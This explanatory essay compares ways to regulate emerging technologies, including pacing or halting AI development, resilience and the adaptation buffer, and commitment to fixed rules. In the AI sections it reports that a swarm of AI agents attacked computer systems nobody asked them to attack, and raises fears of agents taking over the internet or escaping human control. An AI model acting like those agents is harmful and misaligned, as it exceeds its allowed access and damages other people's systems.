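A moratorium would also help established firms that want to keep rivals out. Wansley thinks the tobacco companies' change of position shows that incumbents would often rather enter a new market than close it. But this evidence comes from one industry, and, as he admits, the companies changed their position when no agency could impose a moratorium.

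He acknowledges a larger limitation, which is that randomised experiments may be neither feasible nor ethical for catastrophic risks and take too long when the harm stays hidden for decades. His remedy suits risks like those of driverless cars, where a trial on a few roads can cause only a small part of the possible damage. For an engineered pathogen, the regulator must still choose between allowing and forbidding it.

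### Licensing, halting and pacing AI

Proposals for preventing harm from AI before it occurs range from testing models before release to a complete halt. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for compulsory testing and auditing of the most advanced models, similar to the rules for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model failed testing, which would work much like a licence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, went further in an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The letter had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety.

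The idea of "pacing" falls between these. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. This is close to a pure purchase of option value, because the government would pay now for tools that it might never use.

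By September, Amodei wanted to limit the rate of AI progress, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

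Amodei thinks a pause in AI development made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are capable enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two spent on making them safe could greatly reduce the risk.

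In terms of the two-period example, he is saying that waiting would teach something now but would have taught nothing in 2023. That is plausible as a claim about the science. But Wansley's argument favors the earlier date, since the industry was smaller in 2023 and had less to lose from a limit. If the research that makes a pause worthwhile is possible only once the companies are too powerful to be paused, this is a particularly awkward form of Collingridge's dilemma.

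Some researchers doubt that AI is about to improve itself at a dangerous rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports, as part of its evidence, that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Giansiracusa, one of the critics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, takes such figures as a sign that the technology is helpful and sees no cause for alarm. More code is weak evidence of faster research, but the agents' attacks would justify some caution even if self-improvement turned out to be slow.

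In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the proposal into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to notice in time if safe development proved impossible. Supporters of pacing and supporters of a halt disagree mainly about whether developers would notice in time. Pacing is enough if the warning signs appear while developers can still respond to them, but a halt is safer if the signs may not appear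 in time.

### What it costs to hold back

A ban can create risks of its own. Fracking may pollute groundwater, but the gas it produces replaces coal, which reduces carbon emissions. Driverless cars could cause new kinds of accidents but prevent most of the current ones. Some defenders of precaution say such trade-offs are rare, but Wansley responds that all the emerging technologies he studied involve them. He suggests that a society that banned everything potentially risky might not have antibiotics.

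The two-period example can accommodate this objection by counting the lives a technology saves as part of its benefit. If the benefit is 25 a period instead of 10, deploying now is worth 45 − 20 = 25 and waiting is worth 20, so the government should go ahead despite possible damage of 100. This reply works well for a cancer drug, but less well if the possible damage includes the end of the society that would enjoy the benefits, since no plausible benefit from having the technology one period earlier would outweigh that. The disagreement is then about how likely that outcome is, and nobody has a good estimate.

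Banning a technology also prevents people from finding out that it was harmless. Pacing allows more of this learning than a halt does, because developers keep building and testing models, only more slowly. But limiting the speed of all companies also protects whichever is ahead, which supporters of pacing in industry have less reason to mention. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A regulator would therefore have to make sure that the limit also reduced the danger.

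Finally, the activity may move elsewhere. Wansley observes that a mobile industry needs only one welcoming jurisdiction to keep operating and grow stronger, while those who want to restrain it must win everywhere. How much this matters depends on where the harm falls. A town that drives away a chemical plant protects its own residents, even if another town is worse off. But if a country drives away AI development, a system built abroad may still be able to attack its computers, and the country can no longer inspect the developer.

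The AI companies face the same difficulty among themselves, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Each may prefer that all slow down, but any company that does so alone risks falling behind. Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China during any slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That might preserve the American lead, but it makes China less likely to cooperate. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, which also reports that President Trump refused a slowdown.

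Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead that Chinese competition is not a strong objection. If so, it could slow down alone for a time, but only until its lead runs out, unless China slows down too.

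## The case for resilience instead of restriction

If a restriction drives a dangerous activity abroad, or firms find a way round it, a country can suffer the harm without having prepared for it. Advocates of resilience therefore think governments should put most of their effort into detecting harm early, absorbing it and repairing it when nobody can foresee a technology's risks and people can evade the restrictions on it. Nearly all of them would still ban a few things, so they disagree with those who put prevention first mainly about how many things to ban.

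### Trial and error

Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter attacking the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. The steam engine would never have met that demand. He argued that people learn about a technology largely from its failures, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because the possible harms are endless. Small firms cannot afford this, so risk ends up concentrated in a few large organisations, whose uniform response to a surprise is likely to be late and wrong.

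Wildavsky argued that a country should guard against the most likely or most serious dangers and keep several sources of energy, so that it can respond when one falls short. He wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. His version of resilience can therefore justify restricting a technology if relying on it alone would leave a country unable to respond when it fails.

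He developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but held that learning from error is usually better. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky compare what the two strategies require. To prevent a harm, a government must know what the harm will be, how likely it is and what would stop it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less prediction, but it needs a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and effective organisations, that people can use to deal with problems they did not expect.

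This is why Wildavsky thought economic growth makes people safer. The Econlib article quotes an estimate that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Even if the estimate is right, it is an argument against a safety rule only if the rule costs him a comparable share of his income, which a single rule would seldom do.

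Wildavsky also drew on ecology, as Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* recounts. The ecologist C. S. Holling had found that populations exposed to frequent disturbance cope better with extremes than those in stable surroundings. One uncomfortable part of the analogy is that a population can become hardier while many of its members die.

### Which technologies suit it

In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) turn Wildavsky's general preference for resilience into a set of legal tools. They sort ways of governing a technology by whether they act before or after harm and whether they are permissive or prohibitive, and give an example of where each type should be the main approach.

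| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis: a new chemical | Precaution: making a flu virus more contagious |
| After harm | Resilience: artificial intelligence | Liability: a driverless car crash |

Liability also acts after the event, and it compensates victims, but it often fails for new technologies. Suppose carbon nanotubes, which many companies make or use, damage someone's lungs. She may not know whose nanotubes she breathed in, and no studies of human populations exist to show a court that nanotubes caused the damage. If the illness takes decades to appear, the manufacturer may have closed by then.

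Marchant and Stevens divide resilience measures into two groups. Procedural measures help officials notice a problem and change their approach. They include periodic reviews, monitoring of products already on sale, emergency powers and sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless somebody renews it. Substantive measures are things a society has ready when harm occurs, such as stockpiles, back-up systems, powers to recall a product and "kill switches" that disable it.

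The procedural measures largely overlap with adaptive regulation. One example is California's 1990 rule that 2 per cent of each large carmaker's sales be zero-emission vehicles by 1998, and 10 per cent by 2003. The state's air agency reviewed the programme every two years and eventually relaxed it. Marchant and Stevens say this made the programme more resilient, which is different from making Californians better able to withstand dirty air. The claim that resilience can replace restriction therefore depends on the substantive measures.

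Thierer's doubts about government lead him to a similar position. He cites a Deloitte survey which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated. Some of those rules may not have needed updating, but the figure fits the poor record of planned reviews. He would rely more on remedies that follow harm, such as product recalls and lawsuits, and keep precaution for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic.

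Saner (2013) argues in *The Case for Adaptation & the Climate Change Model* that coping is especially important when a technology is extremely fast-moving, widespread or novel. A fast-moving technology changes faster than its rules, a widespread one has too many users to supervise, and a very novel one raises ethical questions on which people have no settled view. The abstract of his talk, *The case for adaptation in the governance of emerging technologies*, adds that coping is a useful backstop when officials carry out a good rule badly, and that it can go ahead while people are deadlocked over a moratorium. Saner presents coping as an addition to control rather than a replacement for it.

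AI arguably meets all three criteria. But rapid change makes coping harder as well as more necessary, because the people building the defences also have less time.

### Why restrictions on AI leak

The case for resilience starts from the falling cost of reproducing a given AI capability. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. A government trying to control everyone able to build such a model would have to supervise more people every year, eventually including private citizens.

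Controls on a model also restrict its good uses. A developer that removes knowledge of viruses from a model may hinder a terrorist, but also hinders students and scientists trying to combat disease. Bernardi and colleagues would therefore supplement these controls with measures to avoid, defend against and remedy harm. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, these measures could include detecting intruders early, using AI to patch the grid's weaknesses, and keeping backup power in hospitals.

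Somebody has to choose these measures and keep them up to date. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle of identifying and assessing the risks, working out possible responses, and then putting them in place and measuring whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Knowing about a risk doesn't guarantee that a response will be put in place. For example, governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

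Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They oppose most "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Wildavsky's objection to concentrating risk applies to these policies too. They fail all at once if somebody leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. If they succeed, many products may depend on a few models and share their weaknesses, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

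Kapoor and Narayanan sort resilience measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and expertise, for instance by funding research on risks and hiring technical staff in government. The third is direct defences and warning systems. They expect these three to be useful no matter what AI turns out to be. The fourth, which includes open releases of models and more competition between developers, would help if AI resembles earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend it cautiously for now and say governments should prepare to change course. Open releases are hard to reconcile with that advice, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

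### The adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that restrictions leak but argues for using the time before they do. She distinguishes two possible policy targets. One is the frontier, the most capable models at any moment, which need enormous computing clusters that a government can find. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which becomes cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. A task that once took a world-class cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

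Nuclear weapons would present the same problem, she suggests, if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, defenders know what is coming and most attackers cannot yet use it. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can finish their repairs:

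months of exposure = months needed for repair − months of buffer

There is no exposure if defenders can finish repairs within the buffer, the time a capability takes to spread from the best models to publicly available ones. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that this gap is "at most a few months". If it is four months and defenders need nine, attackers have the capability for five months before the defences are complete. A seven-month buffer would reduce this to two months, and so would a forecast that let defenders start three months before the capability appeared.

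A buffer based on the average repair time can leave many systems exposed. If half a country's hospitals need 3 months and the other half need 15, the average is 9, but a 9-month buffer would leave the slower half exposed for 6 months. Attackers can choose to target those hospitals.

New capabilities can also arrive before defenders have dealt with the old ones. Suppose one appears every six months, each becomes widely available four months later, and the same engineers need nine months to prepare for each. They finish in months 9, 18 and 27, while attackers get the capabilities in months 4, 10 and 16, so exposure grows from 5 months to 8 and then 11. A longer buffer would only delay the exposure, because the backlog keeps growing until defenders can finish each repair within six months. Toner says she would not like our chances if AI advanced so fast that several such threats arrived together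 with economic and political upheaval.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private, delaying open versions, and protecting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Toner supports this much restriction, and she wants more tests of whether models help people make weapons, so that defenders get earlier warning. The buffer therefore requires some nonproliferation, but only for months or a few years.

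Repairs go faster when much of the work is done beforehand. Toner, offering a non-expert's sketch, suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building new AI capabilities into common security software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For engineered diseases, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and preparing factories to make vaccines quickly. A hospital that has learned to patch its systems quickly is also better prepared for the next AI capability, whereas each extra month of buffer helps with only one.

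### Giving defenders first access

In 2026 developers tried to create a buffer by giving selected users early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was one such effort. The aim is for software makers to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers have anything as good.

There is some precedent for defenders gaining more than attackers from such tools. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated programs have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these programs, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. The transition still caused disruption. When malicious software first began spreading by itself across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

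Kapoor and Narayanan judged Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. They would extend AI-assisted testing to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, many of which cannot defend themselves. Success should be measured by how many vulnerable systems are safe by the time comparable models are widely available, rather than by how many flaws selected users find. A software company may fix a flaw in a week, but the hospital running its product remains exposed until it installs the fix.

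Selective access can also end sooner than the developer intends. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and someone leaked it online within a week. A developer can avoid this kind of leak by keeping the weights and letting users send requests to its own computers, though an intruder could still steal them. After a general release, users may also find ways past the model's safeguards, which would end the buffer before any open model has caught up.

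### Harm beyond repair, and who pays

The main defenders of resilience accept that some harms are beyond repair. Marchant and Stevens would allow work on more contagious flu viruses only under the strictest precautions, if at all. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond. Toner says that her argument doesn't cover AI systems escaping human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

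Advocates of resilience disagree about whether AI is one of the exceptions. In 2017 Marchant and Stevens thought it was not, because they considered the risk from superintelligent AI "diffuse and distant". They recommended monitoring and kill switches in case a harmful use emerged. That view is harder to hold now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face.

Some people may not recover from a harm even when their society does. Marchant and Stevens mention the hundreds of thousands of workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure to asbestos. Money could not make up for that, and they say prevention would have been far better. Resilience works best for damage to things people can rebuild or replace, such as computer networks, and worst for damage to bodies.

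Relying on resilience also moves costs onto people who did not create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". Those costs fall instead on the hospital that must replace its old computers, or on the taxpayers who fund it. A developer that pays none of these costs has less reason to be careful, and this is a separate worry from whether preparation makes potential victims complacent.

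Wildavsky would answer that prevention shifts costs too. If a country gives up a cheap source of energy to avoid a risk, poor people pay more for what replaces it. In his view every policy decides who will bear which risks, so the objection isn't specific to resilience. It is still a reason to make developers pay a share of the costs. Marchant and Stevens include financial assurance among their substantive measures, which requires a firm to show in advance that it can pay for harm it may cause. Regulators could also charge developers for part of the defences. Either measure would make resilience fairer without restricting what anyone may build.

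Resilience is difficult in practice because many organisations have to do their part. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government would have to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies and build warning systems, none of which it is known for doing well. They think this explains why restrictions tempt politicians, since the president can impose some of them alone. They would rather improve ordinary policymaking, which is sensible over a decade but does little for a hospital with four months to prepare.

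## The case for simple rules that regulators commit to keep

A hospital has less reason to replace its old computers if it expects the government to extend the deadline. Supporters of simple, lasting rules think many regulated firms are in a similar position. A regulator's power to revise a rule can do harm when firms plan ahead, because they may invest less, hide what they can do or wait for the rule to be relaxed. Most of the arguments come from economists studying inflation or Soviet factories, but the same reasoning applies wherever people act on a guess about what an official will decide later.

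### Why past data can mislead a regulator

Suppose an environmental agency has almost never extended a deadline, and 95 per cent of firms finish on time. It concludes that it can safely give the rest more time. Once firms notice the change, many more finish late. The agency had measured the 95 per cent rate while it was strict, so the rate was a poor guide to how firms would behave once it became lenient.

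The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change how they make decisions when policy changes, so a model estimated under the old policy may fail under the new one. This is known as the Lucas critique. One response is to estimate the model again, revise the policy and repeat, which is roughly what planned adaptive regulation does. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, tested this process in a set of model economies. In most of their examples, it settled on a policy worse than the best one available. In some plausible cases it never settled, and the government's attempts to stabilise the economy made the economy less stable.

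Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a related warning that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people. A safety agency might find that factories with few recorded near misses also have few serious accidents. If it then rewards factories for recording few near misses, managers will stop writing them down, and the count will no longer predict accidents. The problem is worse when such a figure triggers changes in an adaptive rule, because firms that distort the figure also influence when the rule changes.

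### Promises a regulator will not want to keep

Kydland and Prescott's main argument applies even to a fully informed, well-meaning government. Suppose an agency orders chemical plants to fit a filter within five years or close. A filter costs the owner 10 and is worth 30 to the neighbours, while closing a plant costs the town 50. If a plant has no filter at the deadline, closing it would bring cleaner air worth 30 but cost the town 50, so the agency grants an extension. The owner foresees this and never buys the filter, so the town misses out on a net benefit of 20. If the agency could not extend the deadline, the owner would buy the filter and the plant would stay open.

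This problem is called time inconsistency. The best policy to announce today is not the one the regulator will want to carry out tomorrow. The agency grants the extension even though it weighs the future consequences correctly, because the owner has already decided about the filter and nothing the agency does at the deadline can change that.

In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, x₁ is what firms do in the first period, π₂ is the policy in the second, and S is the welfare of society. An agency that decides afresh in the second period chooses π₂ so that

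∂S/∂π₂ = 0

whereas the best plan made at the start satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁) = 0

Here the derivatives of S include any effects through what firms do in the second period. The agency that decides afresh leaves out the extra term, which is the effect of the later policy on what firms did earlier. If that effect is zero, the agency loses nothing by deciding afresh. The effect is close to zero for the wording on a warning label, which a firm can change cheaply whenever the regulator asks, but far from zero for a factory that takes years to plan and pay for.

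Patents are one of Kydland and Prescott's examples. Once somebody has invented a drug, society would gain by letting everyone make it, but a government that cancelled patents for this reason would get fewer inventions. Their other example is a flood plain, where it would be best if nobody built houses. People build there anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses with dams and levees once there are enough of them.

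A government could respond with the rule "no flood relief, period", which the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives as an example of a rule that is the same in all circumstances. Few people would believe it, because no government wants to leave a flooded town without help. A ban on building in the flood plain is easier to enforce, because refusing a building permit is much easier than refusing to rescue flood victims. So the argument for commitment sometimes favours prevention over a threat to withhold help.

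The St. Louis Fed also notes that a rule can require officials to respond differently to different circumstances, provided it sets out the responses in advance. The permit reserve in the north-eastern American carbon market is this kind of commitment, even though the number of permits can change at any auction. Time inconsistency is therefore a much stronger argument against planned reviews, which leave decisions open, than against intrinsic adaptive regulation.

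### Hiding good performance

A regulator that learns from firms' performance can make them perform worse. Suppose a regulator pays a yearly bonus of 8 to any firm that meets a cleaner standard, and one firm has a process that would meet it at a cost of 5 a year. If the firm uses the process, the regulator learns that the standard is achievable, makes it compulsory from the second year and ends the bonus. The firm would gain 3 in the first year and lose 5 in each later year, so it may choose not to use the process.

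| What the firm does | First year | Each later year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the process, and the regulator tightens the rule | 3 | −5 | −17 |
| Hides the process | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the process under a guaranteed rule | 3 | 3 | 15 |

The firm hides what it can do, and the regulator may conclude that nobody can meet the cleaner standard. This is the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. If the regulator guarantees that the rule will stay, the firm gains 3 a year and has no reason to hide what it can do.

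*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who cannot commit in advance to future terms. The planner doesn't know whether a firm is efficient. If an efficient firm performs well, it reveals its efficiency, and the planner then sets terms that leave it no profit in the next period. A firm that performs poorly gets easier terms, so an efficient firm is tempted to imitate an inefficient one. The planner can get the efficient firm to reveal itself by offering a larger bonus in the first period, and usually should offer more than in a one-off deal.

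In the example above, the first-year bonus would have to be at least 25, enough to cover five years of costs. That is less than the 40 the public would pay under a guarantee of 8 a year. However, the regulator would have to know roughly what the process costs, which is part of what the firm is hiding. Another firm might also meet the standard for one year, collect the 25 and then close.

Freixas and colleagues also find cases where the planner does best by setting terms so demanding that the inefficient firm stops producing, even though a one-off deal would have kept both firms in business. This makes it easier to get the efficient firm to reveal that it is efficient. A real regulator that did this would learn what large firms can do by driving out small ones.

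The evidence for the ratchet effect is mixed. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found it in experiments on pay and output, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated it. A polluting firm usually has only one regulator and cannot switch to another, so its position is closer to the experiments without competition. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of senior managers based on annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that managers who did well in one year tended to see their next targets as easier, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which suggests that employers can avoid the ratchet effect if managers trust them not to exploit good results.

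Regulators may find it harder to earn that trust. Laffont and Tirole (1988) explain that contracts are costly to write and many situations are hard to foresee, so someone is left with discretion and can use it to exploit what others have revealed. An agency head can promise restraint to a firm, but her successor may not feel bound by that promise.

### Complex rules fit the past

Haldane and Madouros (2012), then at the Bank of England, argue that financial regulators have tried to calculate too much. They point out that a dog can catch a frisbee without calculating wind or spin, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. According to the Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), which summarises their paper, complex rules cost a great deal to operate, rely on models that fit past data too closely and encourage people to tailor their behaviour to the rules.

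A formula with ten adjustable numbers can be made to match ten past crises exactly without capturing anything about their causes. A simpler formula matches the past less well but often predicts better. According to Kwak (2012), Haldane and Madouros found that international rules which let banks use their own risk models could involve millions of adjustable numbers, estimated from fairly short stretches of history. In their tests, a bank's leverage ratio, its capital as a share of its total assets with no adjustment for risk, predicted crises better than the risk-adjusted measures. Kay writes in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation* that the official capital ratios had no value in predicting whether a bank would fail.

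Goodhart's law applies to the leverage ratio too. The ratio predicted failures at a time when many large banks faced no legal limit on it. A bank that faces a limit can swap safe assets for risky ones without changing its ratio, which would make the ratio a worse predictor. Haldane and Madouros recommend giving it the same weight as the risk-adjusted ratios. This is safer than relying on it alone because a bank that games one measure may still fall short on the other.

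De Gregorio (2012), commenting on the paper, doubted that simplification would make much progress without a clear explanation of why international rules had become so complex. One likely reason is that regulators add detail to close loopholes. If so, a rule may stay simple only while regulators tolerate some evasion. In the discussion published by the Kansas City Fed (2012), another participant questioned Haldane's claim that one does not fight fire with fire, since people do set fires to contain a larger one and then use other methods inside the contained area. A regulator could likewise set a simple outer limit and keep more detailed rules within it.

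Haldane and Madouros only partly support the case for commitment. They want a smaller rulebook, but they also want more experienced supervisors who use more judgement, which is the discretion that Kydland and Prescott distrust. Simplicity and commitment are also separate, since a regulator can commit to a complicated formula or change a simple rule every year. Simplicity helps commitment mainly by making broken promises easy to see. People are much more likely to notice when an agency raises a single limit than when it changes one of a million parameters.

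### A quota for a laboratory that knows more than its regulator

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator who knows less than the laboratory it regulates. As the laboratory develops a technology, it learns more about whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, but keeps this knowledge to itself. Even if both had the same information, the laboratory would want to develop the technology further than the regulator would, for instance because other people would suffer much of the harm. Development is irreversible because people can't unlearn how to build something.

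The regulator doesn't know what the laboratory will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. It therefore looks for the scheme of taxes or limits with the best result under the worst possible learning process. One answer is a fixed tax for taking part, followed by free development up to a hard quota. If U is the laboratory's expected payoff and V the regulator's, both based on what is known at the start, the quota L* is the level of development L that maximises

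[U(L) − U(0)] + V(L)

and the tax is U(L*) − U(0), the laboratory's whole expected gain from developing up to the quota. The laboratory still takes part because anything it learns along the way can only improve its prospects.

Below the quota, extra development does not raise the laboratory's tax, so the laboratory stops only if it becomes pessimistic about the technology. The regulator is always more cautious, so it would want to stop then too. The danger is weak optimism, Koh and Sanguanmoo's term for when the laboratory is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would not be.

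An invented example shows why a constant tax on each step of development doesn't solve this. Each step brings a benefit of 1 if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, the laboratory loses 5 at each step, while society as a whole loses 10 at the first step, 20 at the second and so on. The table shows how confident each party must be that the technology is safe to take the next step, considering only that step.

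| Step | Regulator | Laboratory, no tax | Laboratory, tax of 0.6 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 83% | 93% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 93% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% | 93% |

At the first step the tax is too high, so a laboratory that is 92 per cent confident stops when the regulator would want it to go on. By the fifth step the tax is too low, and a laboratory that is 95 per cent confident continues when it should stop. A laboratory can easily become this confident if the harm is rare and sudden, like a laboratory-made pandemic, because every month without harm is mild evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the worst learning process under a constant tax takes this form, and that the regulator's losses can then grow without limit. A tax that rises steeply enough would work, because it eventually stops the laboratory much as a quota does.

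The quota will sometimes stop a laboratory that has excellent evidence that the technology is safe, even though both sides would gain if it continued. The regulator cannot tell this case from weak optimism, since a laboratory in either position will ask for permission to go on. Time inconsistency then returns, because the regulator will be tempted to waive the quota. If it does so whenever a laboratory seems confident, the quota has no effect in practice.

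Koh and Sanguanmoo do allow the quota to change. If the regulator also learns over time, the best worst-case policy raises the quota as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe and lowers it as the regulator becomes more worried. The regulator commits in advance to how it will adjust the quota, based only on its own beliefs, but does not commit to a particular level.

They compare their scheme to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms may test products under relaxed rules within set limits. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had created sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. If the model were applied to AI, the level of development could be the computing power used to train a system, and the quota would cap that power. The regulator's independent learning would be the hardest part to reproduce.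 A regulator that knew only what developers told it would have to rely on their claims when changing the quota, so the scheme needs officials who can run their own tests.

### When a stable rule is wrong

One objection is that a regulator may commit to a bad rule. Hurwitz and Manne, in *Regulating into Uncertainty*, argue that regulators should treat rule-making as a process of discovery, because they rarely know enough at the start to choose the best rule. They borrow an example from the economist Israel Kirzner. Many different fixed timings for traffic lights can prevent collisions, as long as drivers know and obey them. But few timings also keep drivers from waiting at an empty crossing, and the right ones change during the day. Kirzner imagines lights that reset each morning based on the previous day's traffic, so that they work badly at first and then improve.

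Committing to a rule helps most when many rules would work and people mainly need to know which one applies, as with the format of a safety report. It helps much less when the rule's content matters a great deal and the regulator may have got it wrong. For example, if the EPA had permanently committed to its early standard for airborne particles, officials would have kept measuring the total amount of particles after studies had linked illness more strongly to the smaller ones.

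But Kirzner's lights can adapt safely because each driver has too little influence over the next day's timings to gain by driving differently. A firm with a quarter of the market may have a reason to hold back, since its own results may determine the next standard. A regulator can reduce this problem by basing each firm's standard on what other firms achieve, unless the firms agree to hold back together.

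Even a rule that may be wrong can be worth guaranteeing. In the example of the cleaner process, suppose the cleaner level is worth 12 a year to the public and costs 5, so society gains 7 a year, or 35 over five years. If the pollutant turns out to be harmless, society instead wastes 5 a year, or 25 in total. Without the guarantee, the firm hides its process and society gains nothing, so the guarantee is worth having as long as the chance that the pollutant is harmless is below about 58 per cent. The calculation would be very different if the mistake were to permit something catastrophic, so committing to a lenient rule needs more care than committing to a strict one.

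The guarantee also doesn't have to be permanent. If the firm expects to use its process for eight years, it gains 18 under a six-year guarantee and loses 10 under the tighter rule in the last two years, so it still comes out ahead. With these figures, and ignoring interest, the guarantee must cover more than five-eighths of the process's useful life. Limits on new safety demands for existing nuclear reactors give their owners similar protection.

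The faster a technology becomes obsolete, the shorter the guarantee can be. A technique that lasts 16 months needs a guarantee of just over 10 months, after which the regulator is free to revise the rule. A power plant that will run for 40 years needs a guarantee of just over 25 years, and the regulator would have to keep the rule for all that time even if it turned out to be wrong.

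## Do firms get round rules faster than regulators revise them? The record in banking

How long a regulator can safely leave a rule unchanged depends partly on how quickly firms find a way round it. Banking provides unusually good evidence on this because governments have regulated banks closely since the 1930s, most of the rules are numerical, and banks report so much data that researchers can often see how they responded.

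In work published in 1977 and 1981, the economist Edward Kane used the term "regulatory dialectic" for a cycle in which a regulator imposes a rule, banks avoid it, the regulator writes another rule to stop them, and the banks look for a way round that one too. Kane (2013) uses the analogy of children who won't accept their parents' rules. They can disobey openly or find a creative way round a rule, and their choice depends on how much they dislike obeying and on the drawbacks of each alternative. By this reasoning, banks should respond quickly to a rule that is expensive to obey and cheap to avoid, but many other rules may never start the cycle.

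### The cap on deposit interest

In 1933 the United States capped the interest that banks could pay on savings accounts and banned interest on current accounts. A money market fund takes people's money, buys safe short-term debt and passes on the interest. Customers can withdraw at short notice, much as they can from a bank, but the fund is legally an investment, so neither restriction applies.

The first of these funds opened in 1971, almost four decades after the cap took effect. The cap cost savers little while market interest rates were low, and the funds became popular when rates rose. This fits Kane's account, since widespread avoidance began only once the rule had become expensive.

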